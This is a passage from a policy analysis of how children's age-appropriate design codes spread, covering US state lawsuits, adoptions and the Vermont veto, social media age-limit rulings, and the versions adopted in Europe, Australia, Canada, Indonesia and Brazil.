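In South Carolina, NetChoice sued four days after the governor signed the act. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), NetChoice calls the law "sweeping restrictions on free speech". The suit also raises vagueness, Commerce Clause and COPPA claims, according to Loeb & Loeb's *South Carolina's Age-Appropriate Design Code Challenged Days After It's Enacted* (2026). The firm thought the case would very likely give companies more time. NetChoice (2026) asked for an injunction in March. The governor, Henry McMaster, and the attorney general opposed it on 6 April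 in South Carolina's *Response to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), and NetChoice replied on 20 April. In June, Loeb & Loeb's survey still listed the law as in force with no injunction.

Vermont's code faced a lawsuit in November 2026, less than two months before it was due to take effect. According to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026), a federal judge in Nebraska blocked the age verification and parental consent parts of the state's Parental Rights in Social Media Act in June, but the order did not cover the state's design code.

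The Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind courts in any of these states. Appeals from Maryland and South Carolina would go to the Fourth Circuit, and Vermont's would go to the Second. Even if drafters followed the Ninth Circuit's rulings, other judges may object to different things, or uphold an assessment requirement that California has already given up.

### How much of the British code survived

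Supporters say that lawmakers have successfully learned from the litigation. Children Now told California's legislators that many states had adapted their codes to the Ninth Circuit's findings and that California could do the same. *California passes slate of bills advancing child online-safety push* (Dinzeo, 2026) likewise describes lawmakers using lessons from years of litigation. EPIC presents its model design code, which is based on banning addictive features for minors, as a constitutional way to protect children.

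A comparison with the UK's 15 standards gives this view some support. Nine have a recognisable equivalent in AB 2246: transparency, default settings, data minimisation, data sharing, location, parental monitoring, profiling, nudging and online tools. Two more appear in a different form, with the device age signal replacing the British standard on users' ages and the duty of care replacing the one on harmful uses of data. The four missing standards are best interests, impact assessments, enforcement of published policies and connected toys, which California never adopted.

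This count is misleading because the standards do different jobs. In Britain, the best interests standard guides how a company applies the others, and the impact assessment requires it to consider a feature before children use it. Suppose the photo app plans a "streak" that rewards teenagers for posting every day. AB 2246 doesn't mention streaks. A British company would have to consider the risks in advance, ask children and parents or record why it hadn't, and show the ICO its reasoning if asked. A Californian company would have only the general duty of care to meet. If the streak caused harm, a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the harm was severe and foreseeable and that the company failed to take reasonable steps.

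The duty of care gives a company a reason to think ahead but much less reason to write anything down, because a document that identifies a risk could later help prove that the harm was foreseeable. California has therefore lost the part of the code that would have let a regulator see what companies knew, and it has replaced the ICO's power to ask questions early with larger penalties afterwards.

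Legislators learned, in the broad sense that Shipan and Volden use, but mostly about litigation. The committees' comments on AB 2246 go through the court rulings provision by provision and include no British evidence on which rules had helped children. The strongest parts of the resulting law are those a company can check without deciding what is good for a child, such as whether location is off or a profile starts as private. American courts have been most willing to leave those rules in place, and drafters have copied them with little trouble.

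## Which US states adopted, which held back, and the rise of age limits

Most design code bills in American legislatures have failed. In early 2023, a few months after Newsom signed California's act, Inside Privacy's *State, Federal, and Global Developments in Children's Privacy, Q1 2023* (2023) listed ten states with bills that followed it. None of the ten passed a separate code that year, although Connecticut amended its privacy law to add duties to minors.

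The table counts states instead of bills, because sponsors often file the same text in both chambers. The 2024 entries come mainly from Pluribus News' *Minn. lawmaker leads renewed push for kids online safety amid industry resistance*, and the 2025 entries from *State Landscape Online Safety* (2025) by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies against the codes. CSG Midwest's *Nebraska among states with new laws in 2025* (2025) adds bills in Michigan and Minnesota.

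| Year | Enacted a design code | Put duties to minors in a privacy law | Bills that did not become law that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | California | – | – |
| 2023 | None | Connecticut | Illinois, Maryland, Minnesota, Nevada, New Jersey, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Texas |
| 2024 | Maryland | Colorado, Virginia | Hawaii, Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, South Carolina, Vermont (vetoed) |
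| 2025 | Nebraska, Vermont | Montana | Illinois, Minnesota, North Carolina, Rhode Island, South Carolina, Texas |
| 2026 | South Carolina, Illinois, New Jersey | – | No full count |

State legislators made at least 27 attempts to pass a design code by the end of 2025, counting each state once a year, and four succeeded. Three more states passed codes in 2026, including Illinois, where bills had failed three years in a row. That brings the total to seven states, or ten if we include Connecticut, Colorado and Montana, whose privacy amendments Loeb & Loeb also classes as design codes. Finnegan's *Age-Appropriate Design Codes* (2024) describes Colorado and Virginia as amending their privacy laws instead of adopting a code.

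Minnesota has repeatedly tried and failed to pass a design code. Bloomberg Government's *States Ready to Reboot California-Style Kids' Privacy Proposals* attributed the failure of the 2023 bills in Minnesota and Maryland to opposition from the technology industry "and other complications". One complication in Minnesota was that Democrats advanced the design code while Republicans wanted to regulate the algorithms that platforms use on children (CCIA, *State Landscape Children's Online Safety*, 2023). The Democratic sponsor, Kristin Bahner, rewrote the bill to withstand lawsuits and tried again. In 2025 the state instead required social media companies to show a mental health warning, a requirement NetChoice is now challenging.

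New Mexico's bill had two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, according to LexisNexis' *States Following California's Lead on Children's Data Privacy*, but it failed in 2023 and 2024. By the second attempt, Judge Freeman's injunction against California's act had given doubters an argument against such bills. In Bloomberg Tax's *State Mix of Kids Online Safety Rules Muddies Compliance* (2025), Claire Quinn of PRIVO, a compliance company, said some states might be waiting for the California and Maryland lawsuits to finish.

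### The Vermont veto

Vermont is the most useful case because the same governor rejected one design code and signed another a year later. In 2024 the legislature included a code in H.121, a general privacy bill. In *Request for Veto*, Szabo (2024) told Governor Phil Scott on NetChoice's behalf that a court had already blocked similar requirements. Scott, a Republican, vetoed the bill a month later, on 13 June.

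Scott (2024) had several objections to Vermont's bill, only one of which concerned the code. He disliked a provision that let people sue companies directly, and he thought the bill's unusual definitions would burden small and mid-sized firms. On the code, he wrote that Vermont should wait for the California decision and then draft a bill that avoided "known legal pitfalls". The state expected an expensive lawsuit against oil companies, and he didn't want it to also pay for a legal dispute that California was already funding. He recommended Connecticut's privacy law, which New Hampshire had largely adopted, because he thought regional consistency would help consumers and the economy. This reasoning resembles the competition route that Shipan and Volden describe, in which governments gain by sharing a standard.

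Vermont Attorney General Charity Clark rejected most of this in her office's *Statement From Attorney General Clark on Governor's Veto of H.121* (2024). Legislators had delayed the code until July 2025 so that the courts could rule first, and had already made changes in response to the California injunction. Her office would have defended the law, and she expected to need no extra money for it. She also noted that Connecticut lawmakers had testified in Vermont about how to improve on their own law, so copying it unchanged would have meant ignoring their advice.

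The legislature failed to override the veto. Tech Oversight Project's *Gov. Phil Scott's Ties to Big Tech Preceded His Veto* (2024) highlighted campaign contributions from technology lobbyists. These may have helped the industry be heard, but they don't explain the veto well, because Scott signed the next bill over the industry's objections.

That bill, S.69, was a design code without the general privacy law. It also did not require companies to assess which content might harm children, the kind of requirement the Ninth Circuit had blocked in August 2024. CCIA and other industry groups asked for another veto. Scott's office said it was "hopeful" that the new bill would ease the governor's concerns, and Byte Back (2025) reported in June that he had signed it.

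Scott signed while the California case he had wanted to wait for was still going on. Freeman had blocked the whole of California's act for a second time in March 2025, so a California victory can't have reassured him. The bill itself had changed, because the drafters had dropped its most vulnerable duty and separated the code from a privacy law that Scott disliked for other reasons. His letter doesn't show which change mattered more. The lawsuit he feared came in November 2026.

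### Testing the explanations

States run by both parties have passed design codes, although in 2023 party control seemed to explain which states adopted them. *144 State Bills Aim to Secure Child Online Safety As Congress Flounders* (Bernard, 2023) reviewed that year's child safety bills in 43 states and found that Democrats broadly favoured design codes, while Republicans favoured age checks and content filters. The first two adopters, California and Maryland, had Democratic governors and legislatures. Republican-run Nebraska and South Carolina later passed codes too. South Carolina's House voted 112 to none for its code, according to 5Rights Foundation's *South Carolina Age-Appropriate Design Code*.

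In every state where a bill failed to pass the legislature in 2024, from Hawaii to South Carolina, one party controlled the governorship and both chambers. This counts against the argument in CCIA's *State of the States* (2024) that bills had become harder to stop because more states had such one-party control. Vermont gives the argument a little support, since its government was divided and its Republican governor vetoed a bill passed by the Democratic legislature.

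Party may explain what the codes contain better than it explains who passed them. Bernard noticed that design code bills usually told children when a parent was tracking them, whereas parental consent bills gave parents access to their children's activity. Bailey Sanchez, who tracked these laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, told CSG Midwest that design codes typically don't mention parents. Nebraska's code combines the design code and parental consent approaches. It requires companies to give parents tools to manage a child's settings and screen time, and to switch those tools on by default. The idea of adding parental control has since reached New Jersey, which Democrats run. 5Rights Foundation's *New Jersey Kids Code* lists more parental control among the aims of the state's 2026 bill.

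Organised campaigns explain where bills appeared. 5Rights backed Maryland's bill from its first introduction, and a wider Kids Code Coalition, whose members included Common Sense Media and the youth-led group Design It for Us, worked in several states at once. The bills often shared wording. The IAPP reported that drafts in Minnesota, Maryland and New Mexico all asked companies to consider "reasonably foreseeable" physical, psychological or financial harm to a child. Of the three, only Maryland's passed, so shared wording and a national coalition were not enough.

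Bernard was surprised that so many legislators had copied laws whose legality was in doubt. Such copying fits the imitation route, and some of it continued long after the lawsuits began. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3241*, a 2026 bill, still required impact assessments and conduct consistent with children's "best interests". But copied bills mostly failed, and the states that passed codes had usually altered the text first. Imitation seems to explain why many bills were introduced, but learning from the courts seems to explain more of the laws that passed.

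The effect of industry lobbying is hard to measure because lobbyists concentrate on bills that might pass. CCIA's 2025 survey lists its submissions on design codes in Nebraska, Vermont, Illinois, Rhode Island and South Carolina, and to a study committee in Georgia. Four of those six states now have codes. Lobbying probably did more to shape the bills than to stop them. Carolyn Bosn, the Nebraska senator who sponsored the state's code, said she took feedback from opponents throughout the session. The resulting law covered only companies with more than $25 million in annual revenue that earned at least half of it from selling or sharing personal data, and it exempted services that knew fewer than 2% of their users were minors. Nebraska then widened the law's scope in 2026. Passing a narrow law and extending it later is a sensible way to deal with strong opposition, though it depends on legislators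 returning to the subject.

Fear of litigation delayed some states but did not stop them permanently. Bosn expected a lawsuit and went ahead. Future of Privacy Forum's *Vermont and Nebraska* treats the two 2025 laws as different attempts to write a code that could survive First Amendment review. These cases suggest that a lawsuit against one state makes it riskier for others to copy its exact text, but also helps the next sponsor anticipate legal objections.

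The remaining explanation is federal inaction. The Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would give platforms a duty of care towards minors, passed the Senate in the summer of 2024 with support from both parties but did not become law. Federal inaction helps explain why states acted at all, but every state faced it, so it can't explain why Maryland passed a code and Minnesota didn't. The Senate vote allows a small test of the coercion route, under which states should have held back once a federal law seemed close. But Bahner told Pluribus News that the vote sent "a very strong message" in favour of acting, and Nebraska and Vermont passed codes the following year.

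Seven adopters are too few for a statistical test of so many explanations, and they are not independent, since the same groups promoted versions of the same text in all of them. Comparing a state's failed and successful attempts is more informative. Maryland's House passed a code in 2023, but the bill died in the Senate Finance Committee. A year later both chambers unanimously passed a revised version, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Child protection laws signed in Maryland and passed in Vermont*. The governor and the majority party had not changed, and the industry still opposed the bill. Vermont shows a similar pattern, as does South Carolina, where a 2024 bill failed. Better drafting and the support of legislative leaders are therefore plausible causes.

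After the US surgeon general declared children's use of social media a public health concern in 2023, legislators in Maryland may also have become more willing to vote for any bill on the subject. Bahner rewrote her bill too and still lost, which suggests that good drafting helps a bill with enough support but doesn't create that support.

### Age limits as a rival model

Laws that restrict children's access to social media have spread faster than design codes. In August 2025, the Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, counted 13 states with access limits or parental consent rules, according to CSG Midwest. A caption in Cortright's *Supreme Court Lets Texas Enforce Law* (2026) put the number at 20 by July 2026. The two counts may use different definitions, but both are well above the number of design codes.

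Australia has the best-known age limit. Since December 2025, platforms there have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The rule covers ten services: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Companies that fail to take these steps can face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The rule is separate from Australia's privacy code for children. In a June 2026 Techdirt article, Paige Collings of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reported that all ten services had said they would comply, that many young people lost their accounts overnight, and that Reddit was challenging the law in court.

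Early results are mixed at best. By August, Techdirt was reporting that most Australian children had found ways around the rule and that those left out were often the most isolated, including children with disabilities. Techdirt campaigns against age limits, so its choice of evidence is not neutral. But its two complaints are consistent, because if determined teenagers get back in, the rule mainly excludes children with less skill or less help, who may also have fewer friends offline. France tried a limit of 15 in summer 2026, but its Constitutional Council blocked it in August.

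American states have mostly avoided a complete ban on social media for young people. Ohio, Georgia and Nebraska require a parent's consent below a certain age, and Virginia chose a daily time limit. Texas, Utah, Louisiana and Alabama require app stores to check ages and get a parent's approval for downloads. But in June 2026 Molly Buckley of the EFF listed seven states with proposals to keep young people off social media entirely, including Minnesota, Illinois, South Carolina and California.

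Supporters of age limits can make a reasonable case against design codes. An age limit is easy for parents to understand, and nobody has to decide which features are harmful or what is in a child's best interests. It also doesn't depend on a regulator with the staff to review software. But a limit cuts children off from lawful speech, including news, support groups and their friends' posts, and platforms must check adults' ages to enforce it.

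### How American courts treated age limits in 2026

| State | Rule | Court | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | One hour a day for under-16s unless a parent changes it | Federal district court | February 2026 | Blocked |
| Ohio | Parent's permission for under-16s to open accounts | Sixth Circuit | June 2026 | Upheld |
| Nebraska | Age checks, and a parent's consent for under-18s | Federal district court | June 2026 | Blocked, on appeal |
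| Texas | Age checks and parental consent in app stores | Supreme Court | July 2026 | Allowed while lawsuits continue |
| Georgia | Age checks, and a parent's consent for under-16s | Eleventh Circuit | October 2026 | Allowed |
| Florida | No accounts under 14, and consent at 14 and 15 | Eleventh Circuit | October 2026 | Allowed |

The Virginia judge applied strict scrutiny because the law exempted platforms devoted to news, sports, entertainment and gaming, and so depended on subject matter. According to DLA Piper, she accepted the state's interest in protecting children but thought that parental controls, limits on phones in schools and public education would restrict less speech. She also objected to restricting children's access by default until a parent stepped in. The firm advised legislators to rely less on blunt access limits and more on design rules, opt-in tools and help for parents.

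Appeals courts then moved the other way, with the Sixth Circuit ruling for Ohio in June. Its opinion opens with several pages on the harms of social media, which Techdirt calls cherry-picked. Judge Freeman had relied on an earlier decision against the same Ohio law when she blocked California's code in 2025, so that part of her reasoning now looks weaker. In August NetChoice said it would take the case to the Supreme Court, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Ask SCOTUS To Block Ohio Parental Consent Law* (2026).

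NetChoice lost the Georgia case for lack of evidence. Judge Kevin Newsom's opinion, quoted in Reason, applied the same rule from *Moody* that the Ninth Circuit had used in March to revive California's coverage test. NetChoice had named a few of its members that the law regulates, such as Instagram and YouTube, but had not described the full range of services. The judges also threw out the lower court's ruling that the phrase "commercially reasonable" age checks was too vague, because the lower court had raised that point on its own. They did not find Georgia's law constitutional in every use, and a better-prepared challenge could still succeed. Later that month, Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban* reported that the same court had lifted the block on Florida's law.

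The Supreme Court has not yet decided whether a state may set an age limit for social media. In 2025 it upheld age checks for pornography sites in Texas and refused to block Mississippi's social media law during a lawsuit, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the challenge would probably succeed. In July 2026 the court let Texas enforce its app store law, which a lower court had blocked in December, while the litigation continues (Totenberg and Martin, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*). NetChoice was still preparing its Supreme Court petition on Ohio in late October, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026).

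The 2026 rulings weaken the long-standing argument by advocates of design codes that rules on design are legally safer than limits on access. California's data rules failed because companies could not tell what "materially detrimental" meant. Age limits restrict speech more directly, but a company can tell whether a user is under 16 and whether a parent has consented, and that clarity has so far mattered a good deal in court.

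### Replacement or addition

California's AB 1709 began as a complete ban on social media for children. After EPIC and other campaigners persuaded legislators to amend it, the legislature passed a version that instead bars platforms from offering addictive design features to under-16s. EPIC praised the bill for preserving young people's access to online spaces. The bill combines the age threshold of a social media ban with a design code's focus on features. A 14-year-old could keep her account on a photo app, but the company would have to remove any addictive features from it.

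California repealed its 2022 design code and passed another. The legislature passed AB 1709 in the same session as the new code, and Nebraska passed a code and a parental consent law together in 2025. In states that already have codes, age limits therefore supplement the codes rather than replace them.

There is more evidence that other measures displaced design codes in states where the codes failed. Texas considered design code bills in 2023 and 2025 but enacted an app store law instead. Minnesota has turned to warning labels and a proposed ban. FOSI observed in 2025 that many states were turning to narrower rules because lawsuits had stalled the broader bills. Legislators have limited time, and a sponsor who can offer parents a simple age limit may see little reason to spend another year on default settings.

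Shekhovtsova (2026) objects in *California is reshaping online access in the name of child safety* that the state is adding restrictions before it has enough data to show whether the earlier laws work. The criticism is fair, although the courts blocked most of the 2022 act until April 2026, so there were hardly any results to study.

An age limit can also weaken a design code. Suppose the 14-year-old lives in a state with both, and she enters a false birthday to get past the limit. The app then treats her as an adult, with a public profile and location sharing on, unless the company gives everyone the children's settings. Had she given her real age, she would have no account and no need for the code's protections. If most children get around the limits, as critics say they do in Australia, many of the users who most need safe defaults will be registered as adults.

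## How regulators outside the United States took up the code

Most design codes outside the United States began with a data protection regulator. European regulators, like the ICO, already had the GDPR to interpret, and companies had to obey it with or without a children's code. A regulator could publish its interpretation without a parliamentary vote. Three European texts appeared in 2021.

| | Netherlands | France | Ireland |
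|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Code for Children's Rights | Eight recommendations on children online | Fundamentals for a Child-Oriented Approach to Data Processing |
| Published | March 2021 | June 2021 | December 2021, after a draft in December 2020 |
| Author | Leiden University and Waag, a technology research organisation, for the Interior Ministry | CNIL, the data protection regulator | Data Protection Commission, the regulator |
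| Legal form | Advice to designers | Regulator's recommendations | Regulator's guidance on the GDPR |
| Debt to the UK code | Credited borrowing | Acknowledged overlap | Same coverage test, with principles of its own |

The British code's influence is easiest to document in the Netherlands. The *Code for Children's Rights* (Leiden University and Waag, 2022) acknowledges that Britain already had such a code, and its annex credits the British text for its five age bands, including "core primary school years". In the Dutch annex, each band comes with advice on how to talk to children of that age about privacy, whereas the bands have no effect in California's act.

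The Dutch code also changed what it borrowed. It keeps profiling off unless there is a compelling reason "in the best interests of the child", an exception narrower than the British one and close to the one California enacted later. It adds principles on economic exploitation, covering in-app purchases, gambling elements and personalised marketing, and on involving children in design. Under the code, designers should act on likely harm before the evidence is conclusive. In 2025, by contrast, Judge Freeman counted the experts' disagreement about harm against California.

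The ten principles aren't legally binding, though the laws behind them are. A company that signs up to an industry code and then breaks it may commit a misleading commercial practice under the Dutch Civil Code, but this indirect route doesn't reach companies that never sign. Waag's *Huffelen's work agenda offers opportunities for Code for Children's Rights* welcomed a government plan to make a child-rights impact assessment mandatory for developers. But Waag and its partners have also complained that the ministry wanted to carry out only fractions of the programme.

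The evidence that France copied the code is weaker. The CNIL surveyed the public and consulted on children's digital rights in 2020, and published its recommendations on 9 June 2021, according to Inside Privacy's *French CNIL Publishes Recommendations for Protecting Minors Online*. An English version followed in August (CNIL, 2021). CNIL's *Recommendation 8*, on building safeguards into services children are likely to use, notes that participants had suggested many measures that the British and Irish regulators, the OECD and the Council of Europe had also proposed. Some participants wanted the safeguards to vary with the risk and the child's age. By then these ideas were circulating among European regulators, so French officials could have found them in several places.

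The Irish text matters most in practice, because Meta, TikTok and Google run their European operations from Dublin and the Irish regulator leads their supervision under the GDPR. The text's 14 Fundamentals cover services aimed at children and services children are likely to use. In the *ISFE-EGDF response on the Irish Fundamentals for a Child-Oriented Approach*, two European games industry bodies asked the regulator to cover only services directed at or intended for children, but it kept the wider scope.

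Ireland has also gone further than Britain in fining companies over design. It fined Instagram €405 million in 2022, partly because children's accounts were public by default. It fined TikTok €345 million in 2023, partly for a similar setting. Both decisions were based on the GDPR, and the TikTok inquiry covered only the last five months of 2020, before the Fundamentals were final.

None of the three texts could draw on evidence of how the British code had affected children. The Dutch and French texts came out before British companies had to conform to the code in September 2021, and Ireland published its draft three months after the code took legal effect. The drafters could learn how the ICO had interpreted the GDPR, which was useful because they were interpreting it too.

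### A common source at the United Nations

Similar texts may also share a source. General Comment 25, issued by the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child and dated 2 March 2021, explains how the Convention on the Rights of the Child applies online. It calls on governments to require privacy and safety by design, to make children's best interests a primary consideration, and to ban the profiling of children for commercial purposes. General comments do not bind governments, but every UN member except the United States has ratified the convention they interpret.

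The comment cannot be the origin of the British code, which the ICO had finished more than a year earlier. The Dutch code went online on 12 March 2021, according to Leiden University's *Code for children's rights* (2021), ten days after the date on the comment. It cites the comment, mainly in support of industry codes, but takes most of its principles from the convention and the GDPR. Its profiling rule also follows the British one, off by default with an exception, rather than the UN committee's flat ban.

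The UN route was also connected to the British one. 5Rights, the charity behind both the British code and California's 2022 act, helped the committee prepare the comment. A government that adopted the committee's advice could end up with something close to the British code without copying it, partly because some of the same people had worked on both.

In countries that had ratified the convention, "best interests of the child" already had a meaning that officials could look up. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also contains the principle. Both this and the phrase's loss of meaning in California fit Legrand's view.

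### Guidelines backed by a binding duty

The EU has since supplemented this guidance with a broader legal duty. Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires platforms accessible to minors to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. It also bans showing minors ads based on profiling. The article doesn't list the measures, but it allows the European Commission to issue guidelines, which the Commission published in July 2025.

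The guidelines recommend that platforms, by default, make minors' accounts private and switch off features that encourage excessive use, such as autoplay, push notifications and "streaks". This gives the photo app that planned a reward for posting every day more specific guidance than the British code or California's replacement act does. The Commission also expects platforms to review the risks they pose to minors, and does not accept self-declared age as a reliable check. A platform can't escape the duty by banning minors in its terms while doing nothing to keep them out.

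The guidelines are not binding, but they get force from Article 28 in roughly this way:

1. The Commission supervises the largest platforms itself and uses the guidelines as its benchmark when it judges whether a platform has met the duty. National regulators supervise most of the others.
2. A platform that follows them has a good argument that its measures are appropriate. One that prefers other measures may use them, but has to show that they protect minors well enough.
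3. If it fails, the Commission fines it for breaching Article 28, not for ignoring the guidelines. The maximum is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Companies also benefit, because EU courts expect an authority to follow the guidelines it publishes on its own powers or to justify departing from them.

The duty was enforceable before the guidelines existed, and the Commission had already opened proceedings under Article 28 against TikTok in February 2024 and Meta in May 2024. The guidelines added detail to this duty, an arrangement similar to Britain's. But Britain's code covers small companies and most kinds of online service, while Article 28 exempts small and micro enterprises and covers only platforms, which publish what their users post.

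A shared source and vocabulary explain the resemblance between the Commission's guidelines and Britain's code at least as well as direct copying does. The guidelines refer to the UN convention on children's rights, and "age-appropriate design" had become a common phrase among regulators. The Commission had itself promised an EU code of conduct on age-appropriate design in 2022.

### Australia writes a binding code

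Australia followed the British procedure most closely, with Parliament ordering a code and a regulator writing it. The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024, which became law in December 2024, gave the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) two years to write the code. The code will be a legislative instrument, and breaching it will be a breach of the Privacy Act, so it will bind companies directly, unlike the British code. *OAIC's Children's Online Privacy Code* (Read, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports penalties of up to A$3.3 million, and more for serious cases.

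*Children's Online Privacy Code*, from Australia's privacy regulator (OAIC), names the UK code and Ireland's Fundamentals as frameworks the regulator looks to, while noting that the underlying laws differ. Its stated aim is to protect children within the digital world, not to keep them out of it, which is almost the same wording the UK's ICO uses.

The OAIC consulted before and after drafting the code. In 2025 it heard from 337 children, young people and parents through online worksheets, and received 61 submissions on an issues paper. It published a full draft on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 5 June. It received 135 written submissions, 13 drawings from younger children, and 425 responses from children and parents who marked whether they liked, disliked or felt neutral about each proposal.

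The draft text, OAIC's *Privacy (Children's Online Privacy) Code 2026* (2026), keeps much of the UK code's structure. It covers services likely to be accessed by children. Companies must take reasonable steps to find out users' ages, in proportion to the risk, or apply the code to everyone. By default they may handle only the data strictly necessary for the service, and they must assess privacy risks before launching anything new that children are likely to use. Privacy World's *Australia's Exposure Draft Children's Online Privacy Code* (2026) describes the draft as drawing on the UK code while adding new concepts.

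The draft adds substantially to the British code. It also covers services "primarily concerned with the activities of children", even if no child uses them. The OAIC's examples include internet-connected baby monitors and school management systems. The British test excludes such services when only parents or teachers log in, although they may hold more data about a child than a game does. Companies would also have to publish a register of their impact assessments and give the OAIC the assessments on request. Children could ask a company to destroy their data, with exceptions for matters such as legal proceedings and safety.

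Parental consent plays a much larger part than it does in Britain. Suppose the 14-year-old lives in Sydney and the photo app is not one of the services closed to her by Australia's under-16 rule. The map that shows friends where she is would start switched off, because a photo app can work without it. If she turns it on, the app must keep her aware of it for as long as a friend can follow her. Suppose the company then wants to use her location for marketing:

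1. It must first seek her agreement, which the draft calls assent, both to the marketing and to contacting a parent.
2. It must take reasonable steps to confirm that the adult who answers has parental responsibility for her.
3. The parent must consent to this specific use. A request that bundles several uses together doesn't count, and neither does a pre-ticked box.
4. The company must tell her what her parent agreed to and how to withdraw it.
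5. The consent lapses after 12 months at most.
6. Even with consent, the marketing must be consistent with her best interests.

A sensible exception lets a child consent for themselves when seeking legal or health advice relating to a parent. The rest of the procedure resembles COPPA with a higher age threshold, and the ICO has doubted how meaningful such parental decisions are. The OAIC partly addresses that doubt by keeping the best-interests condition whatever the parent decides.

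That condition carries more weight in Australia than in Britain, where other considerations can outweigh it. Under the Australian draft, a company may not collect a child's data unless doing so is "consistent with the best interests of the child", apart from exceptions such as legal requirements. "Consistent with" may be fairly easy to satisfy, since harmless collection could qualify without benefiting the child. The draft code doesn't define the phrase. The Ninth Circuit thought such wording too vague even in an exception, and in the Australian draft it is part of the rule itself, so companies will rely heavily on the OAIC's explanations.

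Rountree, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *Draft Children's Online Privacy Code*, a commentary from the law firm Allens, object that the draft goes well beyond the existing privacy principles and contains flaws. The second complaint is correct. Every impact assessment must explain why collecting the data is strictly necessary, yet the draft lets children switch on features that need extra data, such as a friend map. Another rule allows certain uses only if "the child" has consented, although children under 15 generally can't consent under the draft. Read literally, this could ban those uses for younger children even when a parent agrees. Public consultation is meant to catch such mistakes, and the OAIC can correct them before the code is registered. California had no such stage after its last amendments, and its dark-pattern rule became law with a drafting error.

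Industry opposition has mostly been about workability. *Online Children’s Privacy Code Consultation*, from the marketing industry association ADMA, reported broad support for better protection alongside calls for clear guidance.

The OAIC has to register the final code by 10 December 2026. On 1 December it still listed registration as due, and the draft left the commencement date blank, so companies did not yet know when their duties would start.

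Acknowledged copying explains the Australian code's basic structure. There is also some evidence of learning, because the OAIC consulted its foreign counterparts and extended the coverage test to services the British code misses. It had five years of British experience to draw on, but its published account of the process describes legal frameworks and the views of children, parents and companies, and cites no British evidence that particular rules made children better off.

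Australia, like Britain, is keeping its rules on harmful content separate. In November 2026 Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care, which will take effect in a year and replace a patchwork of online codes of conduct, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026).

### Canada publishes guidance first

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, announced plans for a children's code in May 2025, and his office published it on 20 October 2026. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Children's privacy code* (2026) interprets PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for businesses. The Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code* (2026) stresses that the code creates no new legal obligations, because publishing a document does not give the commissioner the authority to create them.

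Under the Canadian privacy commissioner's seven expectations, companies "must" obtain meaningful consent and limit the data they collect, both of which PIPEDA already requires. They "should" set accounts to the highest privacy level, with location and public profiles off, and should not build profiles of children. The commissioner only encourages impact assessments, which the British code requires.

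The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Consultation on the development of a Children's Privacy Code* lists the UK, California and Ireland among places that "have benefited" from such rules. But Judge Freeman had blocked all of California's act two months before the Canadian consultation opened, so by then people there could have benefited only from changes that companies made voluntarily. The Office seems to have given more weight to the act's reputation than to its record.

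The consultation drew 37 responses. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, respondents wanted the code to match foreign codes, the UN convention and the committee's general comments, partly because consistent rules would help small businesses. The point about small businesses is Shipan and Volden's spillover argument, and the UN convention and comments also give the codes a common source.

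The commissioner is accepting comments on the code until 20 January 2027. In June 2026 the federal government introduced a privacy bill that would set higher standards for children's data (CP24, *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion*, 2026). If Parliament passes the bill, the code would probably need rewriting, but companies would have more reason to follow it.

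### Statutes in Indonesia and Brazil

Indonesia and Brazil wrote their versions into law in 2025. Indonesia's Government Regulation No. 17, which President Prabowo Subianto signed in March, applies to services children may use as well as those made for them. It requires impact assessments and high-privacy defaults, restricts profiling and collecting precise location data, and bans designs that push children to give up privacy. Its age groups (3–5, 6–9, 10–12, 13–15 and 16–17) match the ICO's except for the starting age. Together, these features are strong evidence that Indonesia copied the ICO's code, and 5Rights supported the regulation.

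Indonesia then added account restrictions, which the ICO had avoided. Its regulation sorts services by risk and uses the result to determine whether a child may hold an account, with parental consent as a further condition. Enforcement has concentrated on these restrictions. In March 2026 the government began applying a minimum age of 16 to platforms it had classed as high-risk, including YouTube and TikTok. The age limit may therefore keep a 14-year-old off these platforms before she benefits from the safer defaults.

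Brazil's Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent, Law No. 15,211, has deeper domestic roots. Brazil has had a general statute on children's rights since 1990, and its constitution makes those rights an absolute priority. Senator Alessandro Vieira introduced the digital bill in 2022, and the Alana Institute, a children's organisation, campaigned for it. In August 2025 a video by the YouTuber Felca about the sexualisation of children online caused a public outcry, and Congress passed the bill within weeks. The scandal explains the law's timing better than its content, as with the Facebook leak in California.

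Brazil's statute covers services that children are likely to access, the same test as Britain's, and requires protective default settings. But much of it has no counterpart in the British code. It bans loot boxes (paid prizes with random contents) in video games for children and requires social media companies to link the accounts of under-16s to a parent's. Platforms must remove some material that violates children's rights after a complaint, without waiting for a court order. The statute took effect in March 2026, and the data protection authority, the ANPD, enforces it with fines of up to 50 million reais per violation. Brazil borrowed Britain's test for which services to cover and applied it to a much wider set of rules. The UN convention and Brazil's own law are more likely sources for the additional rules than the British code.

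### Why lawsuits did not stop these codes

Companies outside the United States that go to court over children's data usually challenge a particular decision. Meta and TikTok both contested their Irish fines, but a win would have cancelled or reduced a penalty and left the Fundamentals in place. Guidance is also hard to challenge because it imposes no duty that a court could block. NetChoice could ask for an injunction against California's act before it took effect because the act itself created the duties and the penalties.

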